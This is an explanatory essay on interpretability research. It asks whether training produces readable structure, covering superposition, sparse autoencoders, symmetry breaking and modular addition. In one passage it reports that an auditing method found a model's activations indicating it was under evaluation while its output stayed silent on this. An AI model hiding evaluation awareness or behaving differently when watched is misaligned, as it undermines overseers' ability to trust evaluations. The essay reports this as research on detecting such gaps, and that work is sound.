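# Can a Learning System Develop Structure That People Can Read, Without Human Concepts Built In?

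## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. Engineers choose its general form and a rule for scoring its outputs. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it, often billions of them, to improve the scores. Interpretability is the branch of AI research in which researchers try to work out what those numbers do. One of its basic questions is whether training produces internal structure that people can read, or whether people have to build it in.

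Two ways of training a driving program show the difference. One network receives camera images and outputs "brake" or "do not brake", and training marks only whether each output is right or wrong. A second network must first fill in a short form with entries such as "pedestrian ahead", "red light" and "stop sign", and must base its decision only on those entries. Training marks the entries as well as the decision. Anyone who wants to know why this network braked can start with the form. The first network gets only unstructured feedback, which scores the output without specifying how the network should be organised inside. Something inside it must still respond to pedestrians, or it would brake at the wrong times, but the training does not determine where that response is located or whether it is separate from everything else.

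### Weights, activations and updates

The smallest working part of a network is a unit, or neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so that the unit's output is

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

This output is called the unit's activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. Units are grouped into layers, and a layer's activations at any moment form a vector, which is a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

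Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes an example, and a loss function L turns the output into one number for how bad it was. ("Right or wrong" has no slope to follow, so in practice the loss usually measures how little probability the network gave to the right answer.) An algorithm known as backpropagation then computes, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and each weight takes a small step downhill:

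w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. This is a gradient update, and training consists of a great many of them.

People wrote all of this machinery and understand it. A participant in *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, an online discussion about designing readable learning systems, says that the learning procedure and the procedure for running the network are both legible code, and that only the learned content is obscure. The same discussion illustrates such content as a giant data structure full of entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei quotes Chris Olah, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, as saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Engineers set the conditions for training, and the exact structure develops during it.

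### Features, directions and superposition

A representation is the pattern of activations by which a network encodes something about its input. To read one, researchers try to split it into features, components that each stand for one property, such as a curve in an image or a reference to a particular bridge. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions of a feature. The first counts any function of the input, which would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which would exclude anything a network has found and people have not, such as a chemical regularity inside a protein-folding model. The third, which the paper tentatively adopts, counts any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper concedes that this definition is slightly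 circular. The choice of definition matters because defining features as human concepts assumes that every feature is readable.

Researchers usually look for a feature as a direction in activation space rather than a single neuron. Feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and when several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation vector is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The classic example is word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", so the step from "man" to "woman" behaves like a direction for gender. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* describes how to construct a direction for truthfulness by averaging the activations from several true statements and subtracting the average from similar false ones.

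Reading individual neurons may not reveal a network's features, because in some parts of a network the architecture does not distinguish the axes from other directions. One could rotate a space of word embeddings and undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and the network would behave identically although every coordinate would mean something else. A layer that applies a ReLU to each unit separately does distinguish its axes, so it has a privileged basis. This makes features somewhat more likely to line up with neurons but, as Elhage and colleagues stress, does not guarantee that they will.

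The other obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, and a network can use these to store the extra features. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

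A regular pentagon shows how features in this arrangement interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers as cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each neighbour. It registers as −0.81 on the two directions further away. A ReLU removes the negative values, and a threshold just above 0.31 removes the neighbours. But if two features that are not neighbours occur together, each reads only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which is below the threshold. The only feature that passes is the absent one between them, which reads 0.62. Superposition is therefore useful when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. It would also explain why many neurons look polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things.

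A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. In the notation of Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, it takes an activation vector x and computes

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), then x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec.

The vector a is much longer than x, and the function σ and a penalty during training keep almost all of a's entries at zero. Training also pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry and gives the direction of one candidate feature. This objective contains no human concepts. A person or another language model names the features afterwards by looking at the texts on which they are active. According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial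 model, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". He thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts.

Whether networks need such untangling is again in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata withdrew his earlier reading of the evidence. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars, and it had become the textbook case of polysemanticity. Cammarata now holds that it detected a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America.

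Cammarata grants that the figure of 90 percent depends on what counts as one job. Even if every neuron had a clear job, that alone would not make a large model easy to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) to leave their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as model size increased, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. The same terms apply whichever side of the dispute is right, because a neuron is a direction that runs along an axis.

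### Three things "inspectable" can mean

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse-engineering of a network into three steps: decompose it into parts, describe what the parts do, and validate the descriptions. One step can succeed while the next fails. "Inspectable" can therefore mean that a person can locate a structure, describe it in words, or use that description to predict the effects of changing the structure.

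Locating part of a network is often trivial. Every neuron has a known position, and anyone with the weights can record its activation on any input. But when Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer language model in 2023, Cammarata reports that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 because the rater could form no hypothesis about what it did.

A description can also fit the inputs that activate a feature without predicting how the feature affects the output. Arad and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2, an open model from Google. One sparse-autoencoder feature is active on the word "primary" in its various spellings, so "the word *primary*" describes it well. Turning the feature up moderately had no visible effect, and turning it up a lot made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The words that most activated another feature were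 unrelated to hair, but turning it up produced fluent sentences about a girl whose hair was a mess. Of the 100 features sampled per layer, few scored high both as detectors of input and as causes of output.

The gap also appears outside autoencoders. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL, using only descriptions that GPT-4 itself had scored highly. The neurons fired on 64 percent of the test phrases that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered half of the phrases on which the neurons fired. A harder test is whether changing a neuron's activation changes the model's answer as the description implies. For a neuron described as responding to years, one can give the model "The year after 2023 is", swap in the activation that the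 neuron had for a different year, and see whether the answer changes to match. Huang and colleagues found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their descriptions implied, which is possible because information can be present in part of a network without the network using it there.

A feature's description sometimes matches its effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers edited road scenes to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, or to turn a green light red, and noted which features responded most to each edit. When they raised those features directly, the planned braking tended to change in the expected direction. Because they looked only at the most responsive features, the result shows that such features exist, but not that a typical feature behaves this well.

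Prediction is the strictest of the three tests, and it can separate accounts that fit the known data equally well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, where a finding about gender could mean either that the model uses a person's profession as a proxy for gender or that it uses gender directly. Both readings are reproducible, and only testing their predictions on unfamiliar inputs can decide between them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states the test as a formula. The explanation must predict a change Δℓ̂ in the model's output score before anyone runs an intervention. The intervention then gives the observed change Δℓ, and the explanation passes if |Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ for a tolerance ξ chosen in advance.

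### What people want inspection for

How much of this people need depends on their purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler substitute for the network, used to answer a chosen set of causal questions. People therefore have to say which questions matter and how much error is tolerable before they can call an explanation adequate. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) calls a finding actionable if it guides people to a decision, for example about safety or performance, that they would not otherwise have made.

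To audit a model for a known problem, people can use a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, without understanding the surrounding computation. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really boring technique" that works. An audit for unknown problems also needs descriptions of the activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn an activation into text and a second to rebuild the activation from that text. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was under evaluation but its written output did not mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or readable text, so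 the researchers checked these findings by independent means.

Editing a model requires knowing what a change will do more than it requires a full account of how the model works. Anthropic amplified one feature to make "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model that brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, without having to understand the rest of the network. Predicting what a model will do in new situations is much harder, because the description has to hold on inputs that nobody has tried, and an overlooked mechanism can make the prediction wrong. Learning from a model has a different requirement, because a direction that reliably improves predictions is of little use to a biologist who cannot connect it to anything in biology. Amodei notes that AI systems find patterns in DNA and protein data that often give biologists no insight.

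Two leading teams have moved towards the less demanding goals. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described his group's turn away from complete reverse-engineering and cited a case at Anthropic where simple steering of activations had worked better than more complex methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (December 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards catching misbehaviour and tracing its causes. Part of the reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A structure readable enough for this work may still be far from readable enough for a scientist to learn from.

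### Three positions

Some hold that a learning system can develop readable structure from unstructured feedback alone. In their view, the system starts out symmetric, meaning that it favours no arrangement over its equivalents, and small non-linearities then make it settle into one of them, a process called symmetry breaking. They think people can read the resulting structure without having supplied its concepts.

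Others hold that structure can be orderly without being readable. On this view, people can interpret a learned component only where it matches a concept they already have, and everything else remains a set of linked, numbered entities, however regular.

A third group concludes that designers should build human concepts in from the start. One way to do this is a concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts through which every prediction must pass. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) proposes a version whose internal checkpoints have human-readable meanings by design, so nobody has to search for those meanings after training.

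## The case that structure emerges: symmetry breaking during learning

Training starts from small random weights, which contain a faint trace of every pattern the network could come to use. A pattern here means a particular combination of weights, such as a set of connections that responds to a vertical edge, and its amplitude is how much of that combination the network has. Each gradient update strengthens the patterns that reduce the loss. While its amplitude is small, a pattern grows at a rate almost proportional to that amplitude, so a pattern that is twice as strong grows about twice as fast.

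Proportional feedback amplifies two equally useful patterns but doesn't change their relative strength. Suppose both follow da/dt = m·a, where a is a pattern's strength and m is the growth rate. If m = 1 and the patterns start at 0.011 and 0.010, they reach about 1.63 and 1.48 after five units of time. Both are about 148 times as strong as before, and the first is still exactly 10 percent ahead. A network that learned only this way would end up as a scaled-up copy of its random starting state.

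In real systems, feedback stops being proportional to the size of the patterns as they grow, because units saturate and because two patterns that correct the same errors leave less for each other to correct. The case for emergent structure is that even a slight effect of this kind makes the system settle on particular patterns.

### Two patterns and a small correction

Let a₁ and a₂ be the amplitudes of two equally useful patterns. If flipping the sign of either one leaves performance unchanged, and so does swapping them, then the simplest correction to proportional growth can take only one form, apart from the choice of units:

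da₁/dt = a₁(m − a₁² − g·a₂²)

da₂/dt = a₂(m − a₂² − g·a₁²)

The first subtracted term is a pattern's limit on its own growth. The second is its suppression by the other pattern, and g is the strength of this suppression relative to self-limitation. The feedback counts as weakly non-linear because at small amplitudes the squared terms almost vanish and growth is again proportional to amplitude.

Dividing each equation by its own amplitude and subtracting one from the other gives the fate of the initial lead:

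d/dt ln(a₁/a₂) = (g − 1)(a₁² − a₂²)

When g is above 1, whichever pattern is ahead pulls further ahead. When g is below 1, the lead shrinks to nothing. When g is exactly 1, the ratio never changes. With m = 1 and the same starting amplitudes as before, the final states are these:

| g | Pattern 1 (starts at 0.011) | Pattern 2 (starts at 0.010) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

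With g = 2, once pattern 1 is fully grown, pattern 2 has a growth rate of 1 − 2 = −1 and dies out. If pattern 2 starts out larger, it survives instead. If the two start exactly equal, both settle at 1/√3, or about 0.58, but any disturbance that makes them unequal grows exponentially. With g = 0.5, both patterns end at √(1/1.5) ≈ 0.82 as long as both are present at the start. With g = 1, the sum a₁² + a₂² settles at 1, and the patterns keep the proportions they had at the random start.

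The correction can be very weak, because only the ratio g matters for the choice. If both squared terms were a hundred times smaller, the survivor would be the same, but it would reach 10 instead of 1.

Chance decides only between patterns that are nearly equal. Suppose pattern 1 has a growth rate of 1.2, pattern 2 has a growth rate of 1, and g is 1.1. Even when pattern 2 is fully grown, pattern 1 still has a growth rate of 1.2 − 1.1 = 0.1, so it takes over however far behind it started. A regularity that the data support much more strongly than its rivals should therefore appear in every run.

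When g = 1, the equations have full rotational symmetry, meaning they look the same after any rotation of the axes. The system settles on an arbitrary direction that differs from run to run, so someone who inspected a₁ alone would usually find part of a mixture. For other values of g, the interpretation can still depend on the choice of axes. If the new axes are the sum and the difference of the two patterns, each divided by √2, the equations keep their form but g becomes (3 − g)/(1 + g), so 0.5 becomes 5/3. The same state can then be described either as two patterns coexisting at 0.82 or as one combined pattern that has eliminated another. Competition can therefore produce separate units, but something in the data, the architecture or the optimiser has to determine which patterns count as separate.

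An optimist would argue that because the survivors are few, distinct and stable, a person can study them one at a time. This conclusion does not follow from the equations, which contain nothing about meaning. It needs evidence from systems in which people have looked at the survivors.

### Edge detectors that form in the dark

Cells in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes, respond best to light or dark edges at a particular angle. The cells that send them signals have roughly circular receptive fields, meaning that they respond to a spot in the image and have no preferred angle. Rotational symmetry therefore breaks in the connections between the two groups of cells. This happens even in animals reared in darkness, as long as the cells show their normal spontaneous activity, so the structure doesn't come from labels or images.

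The standard explanation starts from Hebb's rule, which holds that a connection strengthens when the cells at its two ends are active together. A cortical cell's inputs are ON cells, which respond to light at the centre of their field, and OFF cells, which respond to darkness there. The cortical cell becomes selective for orientation when its ON inputs fill one strip of the image and its OFF inputs fill the strip beside it. Earlier models got this result by assuming that an input is best correlated with inputs of its own type nearby and with inputs of the opposite type farther away. One proof established that models of that kind need this reversal with distance. But when experimenters measured the correlations in young ferrets, they found that inputs of the same type were better correlated at every distance.

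Fumarola, Hein and Miller (2022), in *Mechanisms for Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Developing Visual Cortex*, obtained orientation selectivity without the reversal. They added a form of competition by fixing the total strength of each input cell's connections to the cortex, so strengthening some connections weakens others. The outcome then depends on three lengths: the distance over which input activity is correlated (ζ), the reach of connections within the cortex (η), and the spread of one input cell's connections (ρ).

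If ζ and η are both small compared with ρ, the cortex stays symmetric and no cell prefers an angle. If the connections within the cortex reach far enough, rotational symmetry breaks but every cell prefers the same angle, so the animal would respond poorly to a pencil held at any other angle. Preferences vary across the cortex, as they do in real animals, only if the input correlations have a long enough range. When ζ and η are large, the boundary between uniform and varied preferences lies near η = √2·ζ, with varied preferences below it. The team simulated a grid of 32 by 32 cortical cells from random starts. The cells became selective for orientation with the competitive constraint, but all ended up identical and unoriented without it.

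The result supports the general idea that competition can turn a symmetric start into specialised parts, but not the particular mechanism of the two-pattern model, because Fumarola and colleagues' analysis is linear. The constraint alters which patterns grow fastest, the random start selects among the equally fast ones, and the upper limit on connection strength then freezes the result. This is closer to the case g = 1, where the system inherits a direction, than to g = 2, where one pattern eliminates the other. Their model also fails to reproduce the regular, repeating layout of preferred angles in real cortex, and they suggest that this may require non-linear versions of Hebb's rule.

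The outcome is about as interpretable as one could ask for, because an experimenter can locate a cell and describe it in a phrase such as "dark edges near 45 degrees".

### Local filters in artificial networks

Engineers usually build locality into image networks. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, whereas a fully connected network links every unit to every pixel, and its design doesn't specify which pixels are neighbours. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) tested whether a fully connected network could develop local filters from its data.

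They generated synthetic images of 28 by 28 pixels in two classes, one of which varied more rapidly across the image than the other. The statistics were the same at every position. A network with 100 hidden units learned to tell the classes apart with more than 98 percent accuracy, and about half of its units developed local receptive fields, with large weights in one small region and almost none elsewhere. The other half became wave-like patterns that extended across the image. To measure the difference, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio,

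IPR = Σwᵢ⁴ / (Σwᵢ²)²,

which is 1 if a unit puts all its weight on one pixel and 1/D if it spreads the weight evenly over D pixels. In networks trained on a one-dimensional version of the task, the local fields of different units together covered the whole input, and their shapes closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same data.

A control experiment isolated the cause by using a second set of images with exactly the same correlations between pairs of pixels but with Gaussian statistics, which removes sharp edges. The network performed only slightly worse on these images, and none of its units became local. A unit can therefore solve nearly the same task with or without a readable local filter, and the data determine which it develops.

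To see how this happens, Ingrosso and Goldt derived an equation for a single unit with a simplified activation function. One term depends on correlations between pairs of pixels. The other is cubic in the weights and depends on correlations among four pixels that the pairwise ones do not account for. Without the cubic term, the weights never became local. The full network followed the same order. A theory based on pairwise statistics predicted its error accurately at first, then began to fail just as the weights started to localise. This closely matches the argument from weakly non-linear feedback, since near-linear growth comes first and a cubic correction then selects a definite structure.

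The symmetry in this case is translation. The data make each unit's field local but don't determine its position, which is accidental. When the researchers added the noise of training on small batches to the single-unit model, its field drifted and sometimes jumped to another position, which was possible because all positions are equally good.

*Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) extends this explanation by deriving the effective learning dynamics of one non-linear neuron. It specifies which higher-order statistics drive localisation and shows that the predictions carry over to networks of many neurons. Its model contains no explicit pressure towards sparse or efficient codes, which older explanations had relied on. Some non-linearity has to be present, but for Hebbian models, Brito and Gerstner (2016) had already found in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as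 a unifying principle in receptive field formation* that the choice of non-linearity makes only a modest difference to the receptive fields that form on natural images. The statistics of the input and its preprocessing constrain their shape much more strongly.

The main limitation is that Ingrosso and Goldt designed their images to have the right statistics for convolutional structure to emerge. They note that fully connected networks trained on ordinary image classification do not develop this structure by themselves. Other researchers have needed pruning or special penalties to get it.

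### Modular addition

The clearest case of people reading structure that nobody planned comes from a neural network trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The task is to compute a + b modulo p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. With p = 97, for example, 60 + 50 gives 13. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, and its only training signal is how well it predicted the answer.

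Small networks often solve this with trigonometry. They place each number n on a circle, at the angle ωn with ω = 2πk/p, where the whole number k is the frequency. At frequency 1 the numbers go round the circle in order, and at frequency 30 each step of one in the number covers 30/97 of a full turn. The network represents a and b by the sines and cosines of their angles and combines them through the identity

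cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa · cos ωb − sin ωa · sin ωb,

together with the matching one for the sine. This rotates the first number by the angle of the second. It then gives every possible answer c the score cos ω(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct remainder. The wrap-around takes care of itself, because 110 and 13 lie at the same point on the circle.

A single frequency separates the correct answer from its neighbours by a very small margin. At frequency 1 with p = 97, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. If the network adds the scores from frequencies 1 and 30, the correct answer scores 2 and the next-highest answer, three steps away, scores 1.88, so the margin grows from 0.002 to 0.12. More frequencies widen it further, but each uses its own share of the network's limited dimensions.

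The task treats all the frequencies the network could use symmetrically. When p is prime, multiplying every number by a nonzero k modulo p only renames the numbers, and it preserves addition because ka + kb = k(a + b). The solution at frequency k is therefore the solution at frequency 1 with the numbers renamed. For p = 97 there are 48 distinct frequencies, and if the training data include every pair of numbers, none has an advantage over the others.

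Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, followed these circles through training. Many frequencies are present in the random starting weights, but only a few remain at the end. Frequencies with a strong initial signal and a large initial gradient are more likely to last, so a different random start can leave a different set. Networks with more embedding dimensions keep more frequencies, which is consistent with the frequencies competing for space.

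The two-pattern model fits this description well. Writing x = a² turns its equations into

dx₁/dt = 2x₁(m − x₁ − g·x₂),

which is the Lotka–Volterra equation that ecologists use for two species competing for the same food. Ding and colleagues took their inspiration from the same equations, but they found that a set of linear differential equations described the circles well. Linear equations can capture how one frequency affects another. They cannot have two separate stable outcomes with the start deciding between them, so the fit is evidence of interaction and not of the winner-takes-all mechanism in particular.

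A more recent analysis does without suppression altogether. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), a study of two-layer networks, each frequency has three amplitudes, one for each input and one for the output, and each amplitude grows in proportion to the product of the other two while also decaying at a rate λ. If all three have the same size A, this reduces to

dA/dt = C·A² − λA.

This growth is faster than exponential. Without the decay, A becomes infinite at time 1/(C·A₀), where A₀ is its starting value. If A starts at 0.011 for one frequency and 0.010 for another, the first becomes infinite when the second has reached only 0.11. Under proportional feedback the ratio between them would have stayed at 1.1, but here it grows without limit, even though neither frequency appears in the other's equation. The leading frequency's share of the energy approaches 100% because the others grow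 more slowly, not because it suppresses them. No real weight becomes infinite, so the equations can describe only the period before something else limits the growth. They also produce a single dominant frequency, whereas Ding and colleagues found several.

The same proof shows why the structure performs addition. Each amplitude has a phase, which is its starting angle on the circle. Under the equations, the output phase moves towards the sum of the two input phases. That alignment is stable, while the opposite one is unstable. So the phases can differ between runs, but the relation between them stays the same.

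Timing complicates the picture. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, credits Neel Nanda and colleagues with finding in 2023 that a small transformer spreads the trigonometric algorithm over its embedding, attention and later layers. Yang trained transformers of this kind on 30 percent of the pairs for p = 97 and fitted a set of movable prototypes to their activations. The prototypes start together at the average activation. They can separate once their precision β, which is how tightly each one claims the points near it, exceeds

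β_c = 1/λ_max,

where λ_max is the variance of the activations in their most variable direction. Past that point the separation ε follows

dε/dt = (β − β_c)ε − αε³,

a version of the competition model with only one pattern.

The prototypes became unstable after about 37 steps. The network had memorised its training pairs by about step 250 but did not give correct answers on new pairs until about step 8,900, a delay known as grokking. Weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks all weights, determined how long this took. With a tenth of the original decay, it took about 147,000 steps. With no decay, the network had not generalised by step 50,000, although the instability appeared just as early. The instability is a property of the fitted prototypes, not directly of the network, and it evidently does not guarantee useful structure. In these runs, structure also depended on weight decay, a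 constraint the designer had chosen.

Modular addition still gives considerable support to the view that readable structure can emerge during training. Training supplied no trigonometry, the resulting mechanism is exact, and people have located and described it. The mechanism is more complicated than it needs to be, since a programmer would write the same function in one line with a remainder operator. A reader also has to know how waves combine to see more than a grid of numbers.

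### Single nodes in a language model

Language models are far from this kind of clarity. *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* (Rosner, Gross and colleagues, January 2026) reports symmetry breaking at the level of individual units in a small version of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words. This version has six layers, each with 12 attention heads, which work in parallel to carry information between words. Nothing in training assigns a job to any head. Random starting weights break the symmetry between heads. If all the heads in a layer started from identical weights and trained without randomness, they would stay identical and the network would learn almost nothing.

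The researchers silenced all but one of the 768 output nodes of the attention heads in the last layer and recorded which tokens the model could still predict. With a single node, the model could correctly predict an average of about 3.7 tokens out of a vocabulary of 30,522. Accuracy on those tokens was 0.405, compared with 0.27 for guessing at random among them. But when the model predicted one of these tokens, it was right only about 3 percent of the time, because it predicted one of the same few tokens for nearly every input. All 64 nodes of a single head together covered about 3,500 tokens, with an average accuracy of 0.043.

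Some of this specialisation would appear without any learning. One number passing through a linear layer can make only a few outputs score highest, whatever the number represents. Rosner and colleagues calculated this limit for a second task, in which the model sorts sentences into 64 types of relation. The number of labels that a single node recognised was close to the limit, and the limit was about the same for an untrained network. Training still had an effect, since the untrained network predicted only about two labels and a trained node recognised about 4.5. But groups of nodes picked at random recognised nearly the same number of tokens as groups from one head, which makes it hard to regard the head as a natural unit.

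The experiment shows nodes with different effects on the output. It does not test whether the tokens associated with a node have anything in common, so it does not show whether a person could describe the node in words.

### The feature lottery

Yang's other experiments, on sparse autoencoders, come closer to measuring readability. The entries in an autoencoder's dictionary start out interchangeable, and training gives each one a direction. Yang trained autoencoders with 2,048 entries on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and tested every entry on 50,000 words of text labelled with 15 parts of speech. An entry's purity is how much it responds to only one part of speech, such as verbs.

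Early in training, an entry's purity was almost uncorrelated with its final purity. The rank correlation was 0.03 at step 46 and 0.06 at step 178. It rose to 0.16 at step 261, when symmetry breaking should begin according to the theory, and to 0.41 at step 1,000, 5 percent of the way through training. By the halfway point it was 0.88. The correlation at 5 percent was similar for common and rare words, and it stayed between 0.26 and 0.41 for dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 entries. The concentration of an entry's early activity did not predict its final purity in the main type of autoencoder.

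The entries that ranked in the top tenth at 5 percent of training finished with an average purity of 0.82. Yang describes this as 12 times the baseline, but that baseline is 1/15, the chance of hitting one of 15 categories, rather than the purity of an entry drawn at random from the finished dictionary. The median entry finished at 0.56 and the bottom tenth at 0.47, so the early leaders ended up less than twice as pure as either. The result also does not show whether an entry keeps the same part of speech.

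The theory behind the name "lottery" does not establish that some entries lose because others win, though the name suggests it. The theory's equation for interacting entries reduces to the two-pattern model when there are two entries, one dimension and no noise. But Yang's proof that entries keep their early direction assumes weak coupling between them, which corresponds to a g close to zero, where both patterns survive.

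Purity is some evidence of readability, since a person can describe an entry that responds only to verbs. But it is a narrow measure, because an entry for place names, or for a regularity with no grammatical name, could have a clear function and still score poorly. Smaller dictionaries scored higher partly because coarse entries fit 15 categories more easily. The experiment also did not test how changing an entry affects the model's output.

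Comparing two kinds of autoencoder separates differentiation from readability more directly. One allowed exactly 64 entries to be active on each token, while the other only penalised activity and ended up with about 1,000 active at once. The entries' identities stabilised during the same phase of training in both, but their median purity was 0.56 under the strict limit and 0.33 under the penalty. Symmetry broke in both, and the designer's choice of rule accounted for much of the difference in how well the entries matched grammatical categories.

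Separate units may also fail to correspond to whole concepts. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesizes that networks trained by gradient descent tend to form fractured representations, in which the information behind a single concept, such as how to add, is split up. Competition between patterns does not prevent this, because it acts on whatever patterns the equations distinguish, and several surviving patterns may each hold part of one concept. The modular addition network is a mild example because it performs one operation on several circles at once. Someone who found only one circle could describe it correctly but would still have a poor account of how the network reaches its answer.

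## The case that people can read only what matches their own concepts

Symmetry breaking can leave a network with distinct, stable parts, but someone who finds a part still has to work out what it represents. Sceptics think people succeed at this only when the part matches a concept they already have, and that tidier structure therefore does little to help them understand the other parts.

### Parts without labels

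The exchange under *Goal* presents the argument as a dilemma. Johannes Mayer wants to replace neural networks with learning algorithms that people design and understand. His main critic, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, wrote the replies discussed here and almost certainly the opening challenge. Much of the exchange also appears in *All of Johannes C. Mayer's Comments + Replies*.

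A system that acts in the world has to know a vast number of facts, such as that tyres are black, and typing them all in is impractical. If an algorithm learns them from unlabelled data, the result is a giant list of statements like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with some probability". Each statement has a clear logical form, but nobody can tell what it is about. The system's goals would also refer to these entities, so people would struggle to predict how the goals apply in new situations.

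Mayer answered that such a list would be major progress, because people do not understand even the internal structure of present networks. He added that the trigonometric method for modular addition, copied into Python, is harder to follow than the obvious program. Byrnes thought this example unrepresentative, because the obvious program has no unlabelled parts. He thought it more realistic to compare an image classifier that is a network of 100 million weights with one written in five million lines of Python containing a million nonsense variable names. He granted that the code is easier to read, but not by much.

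Byrnes also cited John Wentworth's post *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. A textbook diagram of probabilities might have an arrow from "rain" to "wet pavement". The diagram looks readable because of the English words, but the mathematics would be the same if the two variables were called X₁ and X₂. Wentworth thinks people who compare such diagrams with neural networks are often comparing a labelled model with an unlabelled one. Mayer objected that the post's statements are all true but imply a false conclusion.

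He argued for code because it is discrete, which makes it easier to prove things about. He added that a computer could rewrite a program into an equivalent one with a clearer structure, without referring to human concepts. Programmers already have rules of this kind, such as avoiding the "goto" command, which makes a program jump from place to place. Byrnes replied that rewriting would only turn something "even more inscrutable" into something "inscrutable", since a program that recognises tens of thousands of kinds of object has to be complicated. He also doubted that proofs would help much with safety, because the real world is not part of the formal system used for the proofs.

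Proofs help with properties that need no names, such as whether a program always stops, but they help less with properties about the world. A proof that ENTITY 92852384 never rises above 0.5 is of little use to someone who does not know whether the entity stands for tyres or deception.

If an entity has no label, people can find one by showing the system thousands of pictures and recording when the entity becomes active. If it responds only to tyres, they can call it "tyre". Replacing a million nonsense names this way would take a great deal of work, but another language model could do much of it. A more serious problem is an entity that responds to something for which the investigator has no concept.

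### When a name can transfer

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) formally define what it means for a learned variable to match a human concept. They imagine a person with a set of knobs, each controlling one property of what the machine observes, and a display of the machine's internal variables. If the person turns a knob and can work out which variable changes with it, they can give that variable the knob's name.

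In the simplest version, the person can change each concept without affecting the others. Every internal variable Mⱼ that ought to be readable must then have the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ),

where G_π(j) is the human concept paired with variable j, Nⱼ is independent noise, and μⱼ is the function that turns the concept into the variable's value. Two conditions apply:

- As long as G_π(j) stays fixed, Mⱼ does not change, even if someone forcibly changes the other properties.
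- Averaged over the noise, Mⱼ either always rises or always falls as G_π(j) increases.

Marconato and colleagues call a representation "aligned" if it meets both conditions. Here "aligned" means that the vocabularies match, not that an AI system has good goals.

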